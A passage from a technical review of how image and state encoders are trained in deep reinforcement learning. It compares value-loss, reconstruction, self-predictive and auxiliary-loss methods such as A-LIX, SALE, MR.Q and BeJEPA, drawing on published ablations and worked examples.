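| DreamerV3 | 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP without reward-prediction gradients | 12.7% |
| MuDreamer | 7.3% |
| Dreamer-CDP without the KL losses | 6.3% |
| DreamerPro | 4.7% |
| Dreamer-CDP without the embedding loss | 3.2% |

The difference between Dreamer-CDP and DreamerV3 could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Dreamer-CDP collected less total reward (9.8 against 11.7), so the claim that it matches DreamerV3 depends on giving more weight to rare achievements.

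The embedding loss replaces reconstruction, so removing it made the agent equivalent to an ordinary Dreamer without reconstruction, and its score fell by four-fifths. Blocking the reward gradient was much less harmful, but still lowered the score by more than a fifth, whereas in DreamerV2 it didn't lower the median at all. The reward gradient may contribute more when the gradients from thousands of pixel errors no longer outweigh it, but the two experiments also used different games and different versions of Dreamer.

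### Whether the encoder needs pixel targets

DreamerPro, MuDreamer and Dreamer-CDP all learned good features without reconstructing images, in control tasks or in Crafter. MuDreamer also performed comparably to other model-based agents on a set of Atari games after only about two hours of play per game.

When rewards are rare, an encoder trained without reconstruction needs a training signal other than reward. In the Minecraft task that DreamerV3 learned, an episode can last 36,000 steps and includes at most 12 main rewards. Each step provides a 64×64 colour image with 12,288 numbers. An encoder trained to reconstruct the image gets an error to learn from at every step, long before the agent finds its first diamond.

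Besides being frequent, a training signal must have targets that depend on the parts of the image the agent needs, and the encoder must not be able to satisfy the loss by discarding those parts. The KL losses apply at every step, but Dreamer-CDP scored only 3.2% when trained with just these losses, reward prediction and episode-end prediction. MuDreamer's value and action heads also have targets at every step, but it scored less than half as much as Dreamer-CDP in Crafter. Hauri and Zenke attribute this to the weak signal that actions provide in that game.

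Pixels meet the second requirement automatically because the encoder cannot change the image it has to reconstruct. Losses that use the encoder's own features as targets need safeguards such as stop-gradients, batch normalisation or a faster predictor. The low scores of agents without reconstruction may therefore partly reflect engineering choices. For example, Hauri and Zenke took DreamerPro's Crafter score from earlier work, and DreamerPro, which was designed for control tasks, might improve with settings chosen for Crafter.

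The ablations also can't separate the effects of poor features from those of poor data, because each agent collected its own data. Training every version on the same recordings would remove the difference in data. Such a comparison may now be practical even in a game where rewards are rare, since Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone.

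## When the value loss damages an image encoder: A-LIX and its controls (2022–2024)

DrQ showed that the value loss alone can train a good image encoder, but only if the agent trains on randomly shifted images. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022) investigated why the shifts matter. When they trained a critic on a small, fixed set of unshifted images, the value loss made the encoder less useful than one with random weights. They then built A-LIX, which protects the encoder by smoothing its gradients and uses no shifted images or auxiliary loss.

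### Learning from the critic's own guesses

The critics in SAC and DrQ learn by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which uses bootstrapped targets. The target for the estimate $Q(o,a)$ combines one real reward with the critic's own estimate for the next step:

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q'(o',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $o'$ and $a'$ are the next observation and action, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. $Q'$ is the target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic.

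At the start of training, $Q'$ has random weights, so the reward is the only real information in the target. If two transitions have no reward and $Q'$ outputs 0.30 for one next image and −0.10 for the other, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the targets are 0.297 and −0.099. The difference between them comes only from the random weights, but the critic can lower its loss by fitting it. The target network then gradually copies the fitted values, and the next targets contain much the same noise, since discounting shrinks it by only 1% per step.

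A critic learns better when it cannot fit every accidental difference. It then has to give similar images similar values, which averages out some of the noise and gives the real rewards more influence.

### A critic trained on 15,000 fixed transitions

Cetin and colleagues first tested DrQ-v2, a successor to DrQ, on the cheetah_run task. Without random shifts, the agent made no consistent progress. But when they turned the shifts off after the first 500,000 steps, it did slightly better than with shifts throughout. The shifts therefore mattered most early in training, when the targets are noisiest.

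To study this early period, they split training into three stages. First, a random policy collected 15,000 transitions in cheetah_run. Next, the encoder and critic trained on this fixed data until the value loss converged, with $a'$ set to the action the random policy had taken. Finally, an actor learned to choose actions that the finished critic rated highly.

Using shifted images only in the first or third stage made no apparent difference, so the main comparisons varied the second. Every critic in the table learned from the same transitions, so differences in data collection can't explain the results. The actor's gradient, which caused a separate problem in SAC+AE, can't explain them either, because the actor started training only after the critic had converged.

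| Critic's input | Encoder while the critic trained | Final value loss | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly shifted images | Trained | 0.021 | 86.5 ± 11.3 |
| Unshifted images | Trained | 0.0021 | 9.2 ± 12.1 |
| Unshifted images | Frozen, random weights | 0.023 | 43.6 ± 20.2 |
| Unshifted images | Frozen, pretrained with shifts | 0.012 | 77.6 ± 18.5 |
| True state | None | 0.012 | 79.1 ± 7.7 |

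All of these returns are low for a task with a maximum of 1,000, because the data came from random actions. The best sequence in the data had a return of 10.8. Most of the critics produced policies with far higher returns than that, but the critic trained end-to-end on unshifted images did not.

That critic also had the lowest value loss, a tenth of the loss with shifted images. The low loss was a sign of failure here, because the critic's estimates matched its own targets almost perfectly throughout training but were less closely correlated with the rewards that followed.

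The frozen random encoder is the most informative control. It had the same architecture as the failing encoder and received the same unshifted images, and its critic learned from the same rewards, but the value loss could not change its weights. This raised the return from 9.2 to 43.6, so the images and the random features must have contained enough information for a much better policy. The value loss's gradient therefore harmed the failing encoder, by either discarding useful information or making it harder for the critic to use. If the value loss had merely failed to teach the encoder anything, the two agents should have performed about equally.

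Anand and colleagues had also found trained encoders that did worse than random ones, but only in probes for game variables that an agent may not need. In cheetah_run, the damage was visible in the agent's behaviour.

Value gradients can also improve an encoder. The pretrained encoder in the table had learned from the value loss too, but on shifted images. When frozen and reused with unshifted images, it reached 77.6, well above the random encoder, although both results varied widely between runs. With the same rewards, the value loss improved the encoder when it trained on shifted images and damaged it when it trained on unshifted ones.

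### From noisy targets to jagged features

Cetin and colleagues call the failure *catastrophic self-overfitting* and attribute it to a combination of three conditions: the encoder learns only from the TD loss, it is a flexible convolutional network without regularisation, and rewards are small and rare early in training.

Further tests supported the part about rewards. Normalising the rewards to make them larger raised the failing agent's return from 9.2 to 38.6. Using ten real rewards in each target instead of one raised it to 36.5. A ten-step target also discounts the critic's estimate by about 10%, rather than 1%. Neither change worked as well as random shifts, and Cetin and colleagues point out that both add unwanted variance to training.

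The damage was visible in the encoder's feature maps. Each map is a grid in which neighbouring positions describe neighbouring patches of the image, so values normally change gradually across the map. In the failing agent, the values jumped from one position to the next. Its features were also 2.85 times as sensitive to small changes in the input on average, measured by the size of their derivatives.

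Features like these make noise easy to memorise, because the critic can assign very different values to nearly identical images. Jaeger and Geiger describe self-overfitting as a collapse in which the critic gives everything the same value. Cetin and colleagues instead observed value estimates that varied enormously between observations but responded too little to actions for the actor to learn much. When they varied the action, the variance of the failing critic's estimates was 0.0044, compared with 0.0129 for the critic trained with shifts.

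The value loss's gradients with respect to the feature maps were jagged too. To quantify this, Cetin and colleagues defined the normalised discontinuity (ND) score:

$$ND(z) = \frac{1}{CHW}\sum_{c,i,j}\frac{D(z)_{cij}}{z_{cij}^2}$$

$C$ is the number of maps, and $H$ and $W$ are their height and width. $D(z)_{cij}$ is the expected squared rate of change at a position in a random direction across the map. The same formula can be used to score either the features or their gradients.

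In a simplified case that uses a single row and replaces derivatives with differences between neighbours, the row (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The row (1, −1, 1, −1) scores 4, because neighbours differ by 2 and every position contributes 2² / 1².

Gradients had much higher ND scores without random shifts, and lower scores were associated with better performance. Averaging the gradients over many updates barely changed the score, which means the jagged parts had the same positions and signs from batch to batch and did not cancel out. Repeated updates therefore kept moving the encoder towards jagged features.

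### Why random shifts help

In the DeepMind Control Suite, the camera stays fixed relative to the robot, so Cetin and colleagues doubted the natural explanation for why random shifts help, which is that they teach the agent to ignore an object's exact position in the image. They trained an image-based policy to imitate an expert in cheetah_run, using 500,000 steps of unshifted images, and it performed as well as the expert. A convolutional network could evidently learn the task without shifts when its targets were reliable.

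Their explanation is that random shifts smooth the encoder's gradient. A convolutional encoder applies the same function to a different patch of the image at each position in a feature map. In DrQ-v2's encoder, the patches for neighbouring positions are only two pixels apart, while the random shifts move the image by up to four. After a shift, the gradient at one position updates the encoder using a patch that a neighbouring position would otherwise have received. Each image in a batch has its own shift, so a sharp spike in the gradient spreads over a small neighbourhood. Opposite spikes tend to cancel, while the smoothly varying parts of the gradient remain.

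Two of their other experiments suggest that smoothness in general is not enough. Spectral normalisation, which limits how quickly a layer's output can change, helped in some cases but less than random shifts did. Blurring the gradients with a bell-shaped kernel whose width adapted during training had similarly limited benefits, possibly because it also removed useful information.

Gradient smoothing can't fully explain why shifts help, either. ATC agents in the DeepMind Control Suite did better with shifted images even when their convolutional encoder was frozen, so there was no encoder gradient to smooth. In one Atari game, Crazy Climber, random shifts also worked better than the explicit smoothing in A-LIX. Cetin and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore small shifts may be useful in that game.

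### How A-LIX smooths gradients

A-LIX adds a layer called LIX, for Local Signal Mixing, after the encoder's convolutions. LIX replaces each value in a feature map with a randomly weighted average of nearby values. It draws horizontal and vertical shifts between $-S$ and $S$ and interpolates between the grid positions around the shifted point. For a single row and a shift $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the output is

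$$\hat z_i = (1-\delta)\,z_i + \delta\,z_{i+1}$$

If $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to $\hat z_i$, the gradient that reaches $z_i$ is

$$(1-\delta)\,g_i + \delta\,g_{i-1}$$

The layer leaves a gradient that is the same at every position unchanged, apart from effects at the edges. It multiplies a gradient that alternates between 1 and −1 by $1-2\delta$. Over many random shifts, this factor averages zero with $S = 1$, so the alternating gradient cancels out. With $S = 0.5$, the factor averages 0.5, so half of the gradient remains.

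The "A" stands for adaptive. Training raises $S$ when the gradients' ND score is above a chosen target and lowers it when the score is below, using a logarithmic version of the score that is less sensitive to outliers. In cheetah_run, $S$ fell almost immediately. In quadruped_run, where the robot often starts in an awkward position, $S$ fell only after the robot had learned to recover.

Cetin and colleagues turned off DrQ-v2's random shifts and added A-LIX. For Atari, they added A-LIX to Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), which has no actor. The table includes SPR, which combines image augmentation with an auxiliary loss that predicts future features. Atari scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

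| Benchmark | DrQ | CURL | DrQ-v2 | SPR | A-LIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 medium control tasks, mean | 300 | 326 | 671 | – | 720 |
| 3 humanoid control tasks, mean | 5 | 5 | 478 | – | 592 |
| 26 Atari games, mean | 0.357 | 0.381 | – | 0.704 | 0.753 |
| 26 Atari games, median | 0.268 | 0.175 | – | 0.415 | 0.411 |

A-LIX finished ahead of DrQ-v2 in six of the 12 medium tasks and behind in the other six. Its higher mean comes mainly from four tasks in which DrQ-v2's scores varied greatly between runs. In walker_run, for example, DrQ-v2 averaged 616 with a standard deviation of 297, while A-LIX averaged 756. This suggests that A-LIX mostly prevented failed runs. The published standard deviations for A-LIX can't be used to check this, because in 12 of the 15 control tasks they are the same halfway through training as at the end, which looks like a copying error. But in a separate test on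 quadruped_run with four runs per version, some runs with random shifts failed and none with a LIX layer did.

The Atari result isolates the effect of A-LIX less well. Cetin and colleagues also replaced DER's encoder and shortened its returns from 20 steps to 3, so the improvement over DER's mean of 0.285 could have several causes. Even so, without augmentation or an auxiliary loss, the value loss trained an encoder about as good as SPR's. Auxiliary losses in other agents may therefore help partly by stabilising the encoder, and not only by teaching it features it cannot learn from reward.

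### Auxiliary losses and augmentation alone

CURL adds a contrastive loss to SAC and also trains on random crops of each image, so comparing it with plain SAC can't show which change helped. Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, separated the two by training SAC on CURL's crops with no auxiliary loss. They then added 19 auxiliary losses to this agent, each in a separate version with the same crops and network. In every version, the value loss also trained the encoder and the policy loss did not.

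Each agent ran ten times for 100,000 steps in six DeepMind Control tasks, and the table averages its scores across the tasks. RAD mainly augments images with random translations, and DrQ with random shifts.

| Agent | Auxiliary loss | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without augmentation | None | 160 |
| SAC with CURL's crops | None | 513 |
| SAC+AE with CURL's crops | Image reconstruction | 497 |
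| CURL | Contrastive | 524 |
| Predict-Reward | Reward prediction | 604 |
| DINO | Matching two views without negatives | 638 |
| RAD | None | 666 |
| ELo-SACv3 | Weighted mixture found by a search | 669 |
| DrQ | None | 690 |

Crops alone account for 353 of the 364 points that separate CURL from SAC without augmentation. The contrastive loss adds 11 points, which is small given how much the scores varied between runs.

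Li and colleagues also ranked the agents with a relative score that adjusts for the spread of results in each task. By this measure, 11 of the 19 auxiliary losses did no better than cropping alone. Some were very harmful, such as SimSiam, another loss that matches two views without negatives. The agent trained with it averaged 44, far below even SAC without augmentation.

Li and colleagues count all 19 losses as self-supervised, but several of them predict reward, which sends an additional reward gradient into the encoder. Of the four losses with the highest relative scores, three predict reward and only DINO learns from images alone. The evidence that reward-free losses improve on augmentation is therefore weaker than the eight successes suggest.

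The comparison put auxiliary losses at a disadvantage in some ways. Li and colleagues did not tune the weight of each loss separately, although their own tests show that weights affect the score. When an agent predicted both its next features and its reward, the feature prediction dominated the combined loss because the features had more elements. Giving the two predictions equal weight raised the cheetah_run score from 12 to 216. The single-loss agents also used CURL's crops instead of DrQ's shifts, so their lower scores don't show that an auxiliary loss would be useless in DrQ.

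ELo-SACv3 gave auxiliary losses a better chance by using an evolutionary algorithm to choose the weights of six losses and the strength of the crops, guided by results on all six test tasks. It still scored slightly below DrQ, although its relative score was just above RAD's.

Pretraining the encoder did not reverse the result. The best reconstruction version averaged 672 after pretraining on 100,000 steps of data and training normally for another 100,000. An agent that trained normally with crops for all 200,000 steps averaged 776. On a real robot arm reaching for a cube, SAC with crops again did better than CURL and an earlier searched mixture. It also beat DrQ, so the best augmentation in simulation was not the best on the robot.

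On Atari, by contrast, adding crops to DER lowered its overall relative score from 2.1 to −2.2 across seven games with 20 runs each, while an agent with a reconstruction loss reached 4.8, the best of all those tested. One possible reason is that augmentation had less damage to prevent in DER, which already uses 20-step returns and an encoder with large strides that keep neighbouring patches from overlapping. Cetin and colleagues identify both features as protection against self-overfitting.

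Auxiliary losses also appear more useful when rewards are rare. In Cetin and colleagues' longer training runs, CURL beat DrQ by 499 to 316 in a cartpole task with rare rewards and by 678 to 397 in reacher_hard. In cheetah_run, where speed earns reward continuously, CURL lost by 590 to 835. Results on some tasks varied widely between runs, but the pattern agrees with ATC's, whose advantage was also greatest with rare rewards. Nearly all of CURL's apparent gain in the six standard control tasks came from augmentation, but that conclusion does not extend to Atari or to tasks with rare rewards.

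Li and colleagues also tested whether better agents had features that described the robot more accurately. In cartpole_swingup, they trained a small nonlinear network to predict the true state from each encoder's features. Agents with lower prediction error tended to score higher, with a correlation of −0.63 between error and score. Three other measures, including how similar the features of consecutive images were, had weaker correlations with score. All the encoders processed images collected by the same separate agents, so differences between test images did not affect the comparison.

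### Training values by classification

Augmentation and A-LIX both leave the value loss as a squared error. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, changed the loss itself. Their critics do not output a single number. They assign probabilities $\hat p_i$ to a set of evenly spaced values $z_i$, and the value estimate is the average, $Q = \sum_i \hat p_i z_i$. Training then becomes a classification problem with the cross-entropy loss

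$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log \hat p_i$$

where the $p_i$ are the target probabilities.

The most successful version, HL-Gauss, converts an ordinary TD target into these probabilities by spreading it over nearby values with a bell curve. For example, with whole-number values, a target of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 0.75, the probabilities are about 0.13 for 1, 0.46 for 2, 0.34 for 3 and 0.05 for 4, with the rest shared among the few other values. The average is still 2.3, and a small error in the target moves only some of the probability.

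On 60 Atari games, HL-Gauss clearly outperformed squared error in DQN, an agent that learns action values and has no actor. Farebrother and colleagues then took networks trained for 200 million frames and tested whether the features in the last layer before the output could support learning a new policy from scratch. Features learned by classification supported this better than features learned by regression.

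Both kinds of agent had the same reward rule, so the form of the value loss can affect features even when the reward rule does not change. But each network learned from games played by its own policy. Better play may have provided better training images, and the test does not separate that effect from the effect of the gradient.

Other experiments narrowed down why classification helped. Keeping the probability outputs but training their average with squared error brought no gain, so the cross-entropy loss was essential. Putting all the target probability on the two values nearest the target performed worse than ordinary regression in the online Atari test, which suggests that spreading the probability more widely also matters.

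Classification also worked better with larger networks. In a test on many variants of Asteroids, agents trained with squared error got much worse as their convolutional networks grew beyond a certain size, while agents trained with HL-Gauss improved slightly. In DrQ, larger encoders had also tended to do worse when trained without random shifts.

Farebrother and colleagues argue that HL-Gauss helps partly because it overfits noisy targets less. When they added random noise to the rewards in recorded games, HL-Gauss lost performance more slowly than regression. Their standard Atari games repeat the agent's previous action 25% of the time, which makes outcomes unpredictable. When they removed this randomness, HL-Gauss and regression performed about equally.

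That last result casts doubt on whether classification would fix self-overfitting. A critic's initial predictions are just as random in a deterministic game, so if HL-Gauss protected against them, it should still have had an advantage there. But self-overfitting may not have badly affected DQN's encoder. Training a classification critic on the 15,000 unshifted cheetah_run transitions would test this directly, but neither group did so.

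## Encoders trained apart from the value function (2023–2026)

When an encoder works from images, it is hard to tell whether a loss harms vision or learning in general, because the encoder has to find the robot in thousands of pixels. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on the simulated robot's physical state, given as a list of numbers. Letting the value loss train the encoder still lowered scores in all five tasks tested, by about a quarter on average.

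### How SALE works

SALE stands for state-action learned embeddings. One network turns the state $s$ into features $z^s$, and another combines these with an action $a$ to produce features $z^{sa}$. Both learn by predicting the features of the next state $s'$:

$$z^s = f(s), \qquad z^{sa} = g(z^s, a), \qquad L = \big\|z^{sa} - \mathrm{sg}(z^{s'})\big\|^2$$

This is self-prediction, since the target comes from the encoder's own output, behind a stop-gradient (sg). Nothing in the loss depends on reward.

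Fujimoto and colleagues created TD7 by adding SALE to TD3, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. The critic receives the embeddings $z^{sa}$ and $z^s$, and the actor receives $z^s$, but neither sends gradients back into the encoders $f$ and $g$. TD7 also replays transitions with large temporal-difference errors more often and can save its best policy as a checkpoint.

The critic and actor also receive the original state through their own linear layer. The value and policy losses train this layer, so it can supply information that the detached encoder leaves out. When the critic received only $z^{sa}$, scores fell in every task, by 25% in Humanoid.

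A detached encoder keeps changing while the critic learns from it, so TD7 gives the critic and actor a frozen copy and refreshes it every 250 training steps. In Ant, an action has 8 numbers but $z^{sa}$ has 256, and this wider input sometimes led the critic to give extremely high values to actions it had rarely seen. TD7 prevents this by clipping the value targets to the range seen so far.

### Letting the value loss into SALE's encoder

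In the main ablation, the value loss and the self-prediction loss, with weight $\beta$ on the latter, jointly trained $f$ and $g$. The table gives average scores over ten runs after 1 million steps, without checkpoints. Scores are not comparable between tasks.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, detached encoder | 17,123 | 3,361 | 5,718 | 8,605 | 7,381 |
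| End-to-end with value loss, β = 0.1 | 16,186 | 1,820 | 5,013 | 6,601 | 5,076 |
| End-to-end with value loss, β = 1 | 15,775 | 1,779 | 4,882 | 6,604 | 5,880 |
| End-to-end with value loss, β = 10 | 16,472 | 1,534 | 4,900 | 6,626 | 5,279 |
| Detached, without the frozen copy | 17,116 | 2,262 | 5,835 | 8,027 | 7,334 |
| TD3 | 10,574 | 3,226 | 3,946 | 3,942 | 5,165 |

The detached encoder did better in all 15 comparisons. The 95% confidence intervals are clearly separate in Hopper and Humanoid but overlap in Walker2d and Ant.

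The end-to-end versions also could not use the frozen copy of the encoder, because the value loss can only train the current encoder. Removing the copy alone cut the Hopper score by a third, so much of the damage in that task may not come from the value gradient. Removing it made little difference in Humanoid, where the end-to-end scores were still 20% to 31% lower. Averaged over the five tasks, the version with β = 1 scored about 17% below the detached version without a frozen copy, which is a fairer estimate of the harm from the value gradient because neither version uses the copy.

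Raising β a hundredfold hardly changed the results. If the value gradient were merely outweighing self-prediction, a larger β should have helped, unless even β = 10 was too small. Fujimoto and colleagues did not report the sizes of the two gradients, so the ablation can't show whether the value gradient was outweighing self-prediction.

A separate test trained the same encoder with the value loss alone. The actor received only the original state, and all versions used checkpoints.

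| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD7 | 17,434 | 3,512 | 6,097 | 8,509 | 7,429 |
| Encoder trained by value loss alone | 15,639 | 3,544 | 5,350 | 6,003 | 5,480 |
| No encoder | 12,981 | 3,536 | 5,237 | 5,296 | 6,263 |

In HalfCheetah, the larger network accounted for about 60% of TD7's gain even though it learned only from the value loss. In Humanoid, it made the agent worse, so SALE's advantage there must come from the encoder's training signal or the actor's access to the features, not from the extra layers.

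### A harmful target without reward

These results indicate that value gradients can harm an ordinary fully connected network too. Cetin and colleagues had traced the failure of an image encoder to jagged gradients across its convolutional feature maps. SALE's encoder has no such maps, and its input already contains the quantities that an image encoder would have to find.

Another of SALE's ablations suggests that reward may not be the main problem. Fujimoto and colleagues kept the encoder detached but changed its target from the next state's features to the joint features of the next state and next action. The target then depended on the current policy's choice of action but still contained no reward. Scores fell by 21% on average, nearly as much as with end-to-end training.

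Both harmful versions have a target that changes as the policy improves. A value estimate changes with the policy and, through bootstrapping, with the critic's own errors, while the next state after a given action does not, because the simulator's physics stays the same.

The effect of adding reward prediction to the encoder's loss supports this reading, since the reward for a given state and action is also fixed. The addition changed scores by no more than 10% in any of the five tasks, and two scores rose or stayed within 1%. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that including the reward has little impact.

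TD7 also learned well from recorded data, where every agent trains on the same experience. It scored a total of 784 on nine datasets, compared with 671 for an earlier adaptation of TD3 to recorded data. But SALE is not the only difference between the two agents, and Fujimoto and colleagues ran the end-to-end ablation only with agents that collected their own data.

### What self-prediction keeps in a linear case

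*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in linear models, a stop-gradient on the target keeps a self-predictive encoder from collapsing to the same features for every state.

The argument is short. Suppose the features are $z = \Phi^\top x$ and a matrix $P$ predicts the next features as $P^\top z$. With the target held constant, the gradient with respect to the encoder is

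$$\nabla_\Phi L = \mathbb{E}\big[x\,(P^\top z - z')^\top\big]P^\top$$

up to a constant factor. If $P$ is the best linear predictor for the current features, its errors are uncorrelated with $z$, so $\Phi^\top \nabla_\Phi L = 0$. Small gradient steps then leave $\Phi^\top\Phi$ unchanged. Features that start out distinct stay distinct, and none of them can shrink to zero. The condition that $P$ keeps up with the encoder helps explain why agents such as Dreamer-CDP train the predictor faster.

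Avoiding collapse does not guarantee useful features. For example, a state might have two independent inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with variance 1. At each step, $x_1$ keeps 90% of its value and $x_2$ keeps 50%, and new noise keeps their variances at 1. The encoder can produce only one feature, $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and starts with both weights at 0.71.

The best prediction of the next feature is $0.7z$, halfway between the two rates. A gradient step on half the squared error moves $w_1$ in proportion to $0.7 \times (0.9 - 0.7)\,w_1 = 0.10$ and $w_2$ in proportion to $0.7 \times (0.5 - 0.7)\,w_2 = -0.10$. Self-prediction thus moves the feature toward $x_1$, which persists longer, and continued training removes $x_2$ completely.

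If the reward equals $x_2$, an encoder that keeps only $x_1$ contains no information about the true value, which is $x_2/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.5) = 1.98\,x_2$ with a discount of 0.99. A value loss with this target and the best linear head moves the two weights in proportion to −1.39 and 1.39, which is 14 times as strong as the other loss's effect and in the opposite direction. When both losses train the encoder from these starting weights, the feature ends up at $x_2$ if the value loss has a relative weight above about 0.07, and at $x_1$ if it is lower.

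The example gives the value loss perfect targets, which a real critic never has. It also creates a conflict by limiting the encoder to one feature. With two features, the encoder could keep both inputs, and self-prediction would not push it to discard either. Self-prediction can therefore work alone when the encoder has enough capacity, or when the most predictable parts of the state are also the ones that matter for reward. The second condition fails when an image has a slowly moving background that is easy to predict but irrelevant to reward.

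In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) compared self-prediction with reconstruction using a linear analysis. They concluded that self-prediction is a helpful auxiliary loss alongside value learning, while reconstruction can provide more useful features when it trains an encoder alone. Their experiments with nonlinear networks agreed with these conclusions.

Unlike self-prediction, reconstructing the state with a single linear feature keeps the input that varies most, regardless of how long it persists. If $x_2$ varied more than $x_1$ in the example, reconstruction would keep $x_2$, which determines reward, while self-prediction would still drop it. But reconstruction, rather than self-prediction, would keep a large distraction that changes rapidly.

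SALE trains its encoder by self-prediction without a value loss, which seems to contradict the view that self-prediction needs one. But its critic also takes the original state as input. Because the value loss trains the critic, the critic can still learn to use anything the encoder drops, and the self-predictive features only have to add something useful. An image agent with a detached encoder has no equivalent way to recover what the encoder drops.

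### Reward prediction in place of the value loss: MR.Q

An encoder can learn the information needed to compute the value without the value loss if it is trained to predict both the reward and its own next features. Suppose input $a$ is the current reward, and input $b$ becomes the next step's $a$. If each new $b$ is random with an average of zero and the discount factor is 0.99, the value is $a + 0.99b$. An encoder trained only to predict the current reward can ignore $b$, but one that must also predict its next features needs $b$ because those features include the next $a$.

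In the general linear case, if $w^\top z$ predicts the reward and $Mz$ predicts the next features under a fixed policy, then the value is

$$V = w^\top z + \gamma\, w^\top M z + \gamma^2 w^\top M^2 z + \dots = w^\top(I - \gamma M)^{-1} z$$

Every term depends only on $z$, so a linear head can compute the value from features that never received a value gradient. *Bridging State and History Representations* treats this combination of reward prediction and self-prediction as the common idea behind many earlier methods. It also shows that features that can predict both optimal values and themselves must be able to predict reward, because the reward is the difference between the current value and the discounted value expected at the next step. A value loss and reward prediction can therefore replace each other.

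Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) built their agent MR.Q on this idea in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Its encoder learns to predict the reward, the next features and whether the episode ends, so it receives gradients from reward prediction but not from the value and policy losses. Unlike results from agents with purely contrastive encoders, MR.Q's success is therefore not evidence that an encoder can do without reward.

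This could also explain why reward prediction had little effect in SALE. SALE's critic can infer the reward from the original state, but MR.Q's critic depends on the learned features. MR.Q uses the same hyperparameters for numerical states and images, and with images the critic gets all its information from the encoder.

### Two unsupervised gradients on one encoder: BeJEPA

None of these comparisons measured how strongly each loss was changing the encoder. *BeJEPA* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this for an agent that controls a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. Both gradients it measured come from unsupervised encoder losses that contain no reward, though one of these losses is built much like a value loss.

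The encoder turns the robot's state, including its position and heading, into 256 features. A goal is simply another state passed through the same encoder. Two predictors work from these features:

- The Dynamic predictor estimates the next state's features from the current features and action, as in SALE.
- The Successor predictor estimates a discounted average of all future features while the robot pursues a given goal.

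The Successor's target is

$$y = (1-\gamma)\,z_t + \gamma\,\bar S(z_{t+1}, z_g)$$

where $z_g$ is the goal's features and $\bar S$ is a slowly updated copy of the predictor. With $\gamma = 0.98$, only 2% of the target comes from the current state, and the rest is the network's own estimate. The inner product of the Successor's output and $z_g$ gives the value of pursuing the goal, where the implied reward is the similarity between the current state and the goal.

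The actor learns to choose actions whose predicted consequences have a high value, but its gradient does not reach the encoder. Extra losses discourage redundant features and preserve detail about the robot's wrists. The policy still affects the encoder through the data it collects and through the Successor's targets.

Yan and colleagues trained versions in which one predictor's gradients did not reach the encoder. Both predictors still learned, and the actor's objective stayed the same. The table shows how closely each version approached a commanded position and heading, and its average error during the attempt.

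| Version | Closest position (m) | Mean position error (m) | Closest heading | Mean heading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gradients train the encoder | 0.159 | 0.642 | 2.47° | 24.02° |
| Successor gradient stopped | 0.221 | 0.885 | 3.19° | 25.41° |
| Dynamic gradient stopped | 0.645 | 1.231 | 4.76° | 34.10° |
| One merged predictor | 0.666 | 1.348 | 6.41° | 35.81° |

Stopping the Dynamic gradient nearly doubled the mean position error. Stopping the Successor gradient raised it by 38% but hardly affected the mean heading error. The table reports no spread between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

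In both this ranking and SALE's results, predicting the next state was the better way to train an encoder on its own. But adding a bootstrapped loss helped BeJEPA, whereas adding the value loss hurt SALE. One possible reason is that the Successor predicts 256 numbers at each step rather than a single value. Another is that BeJEPA's encoder starts training with a learning rate 30 times lower than that of its predictors, while all of TD7's networks share one learning rate. Neither paper tests these explanations.

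### Alignment and size during training

To measure how the gradients interact, Yan and colleagues computed the cosine of the angle between them at the encoder's weights:

$$c = \frac{\langle g_D, g_S\rangle}{\|g_D\|\,\|g_S\|}$$

A value of 1 means the two losses' gradients point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and a negative value means they conflict. The ratio of the gradients' sizes, including the weight $\lambda_D$ on the Dynamic loss, shows which loss has more influence. The last two columns of the table below divide out $\lambda_D$ to show the ratio of the raw gradients' sizes.

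| Training transitions | Mean cosine | Dynamic/Successor ratio, weighted | Weight on Dynamic loss | Ratio without the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 million | – | 2.63 | 0.1 | 26 |
| 5–10 million | – | 1.02 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 15–30 million | 0.160 | 0.39 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| 30–100 million | 0.226 | 0.20 | 0.1 falling to 0.001 | about 4 |
| After 100 million | 0.069 | 0.0031 | 0.001 | 3.1 |

Yan and colleagues interpret the measurements as showing that Dynamic first establishes useful features and Successor then organises them around long-term behaviour. The early part of this account has good support. The weight on the Dynamic loss stayed at 0.1 for the first 30 million transitions, so the ratio fell from 2.63 to 0.39 because the gradients themselves changed.

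The later fall in the ratio is mostly due to the training schedule, which cut the Dynamic loss's weight by a factor of 100 between 30 and 100 million transitions. With that weight divided out, the ratio stayed between roughly 3 and 4, so the raw Dynamic gradient was larger throughout. The figure of 4 is approximate because it uses the weight halfway through the decay. Successor's late dominance is therefore a result of the chosen weights and isn't evidence of what the encoder needed.

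The encoder's learning rate also fell by a factor of 100 between 50 and 150 million transitions, so the loss that dominated at the end could do little to change the features. If the version without the Successor gradient kept the same weight schedule, its encoder received only a very weak signal from prediction late in training, which might partly explain that version's higher error.

The cosines were positive in every logged interval, so on average a small step that reduced one loss also slightly reduced the other. But even the highest mean in the table, 0.226, corresponds to an angle of about 77 degrees, so the two gradients were close to perpendicular and mostly pushed the encoder in different directions. This fits the ablation, in which both gradients contributed.

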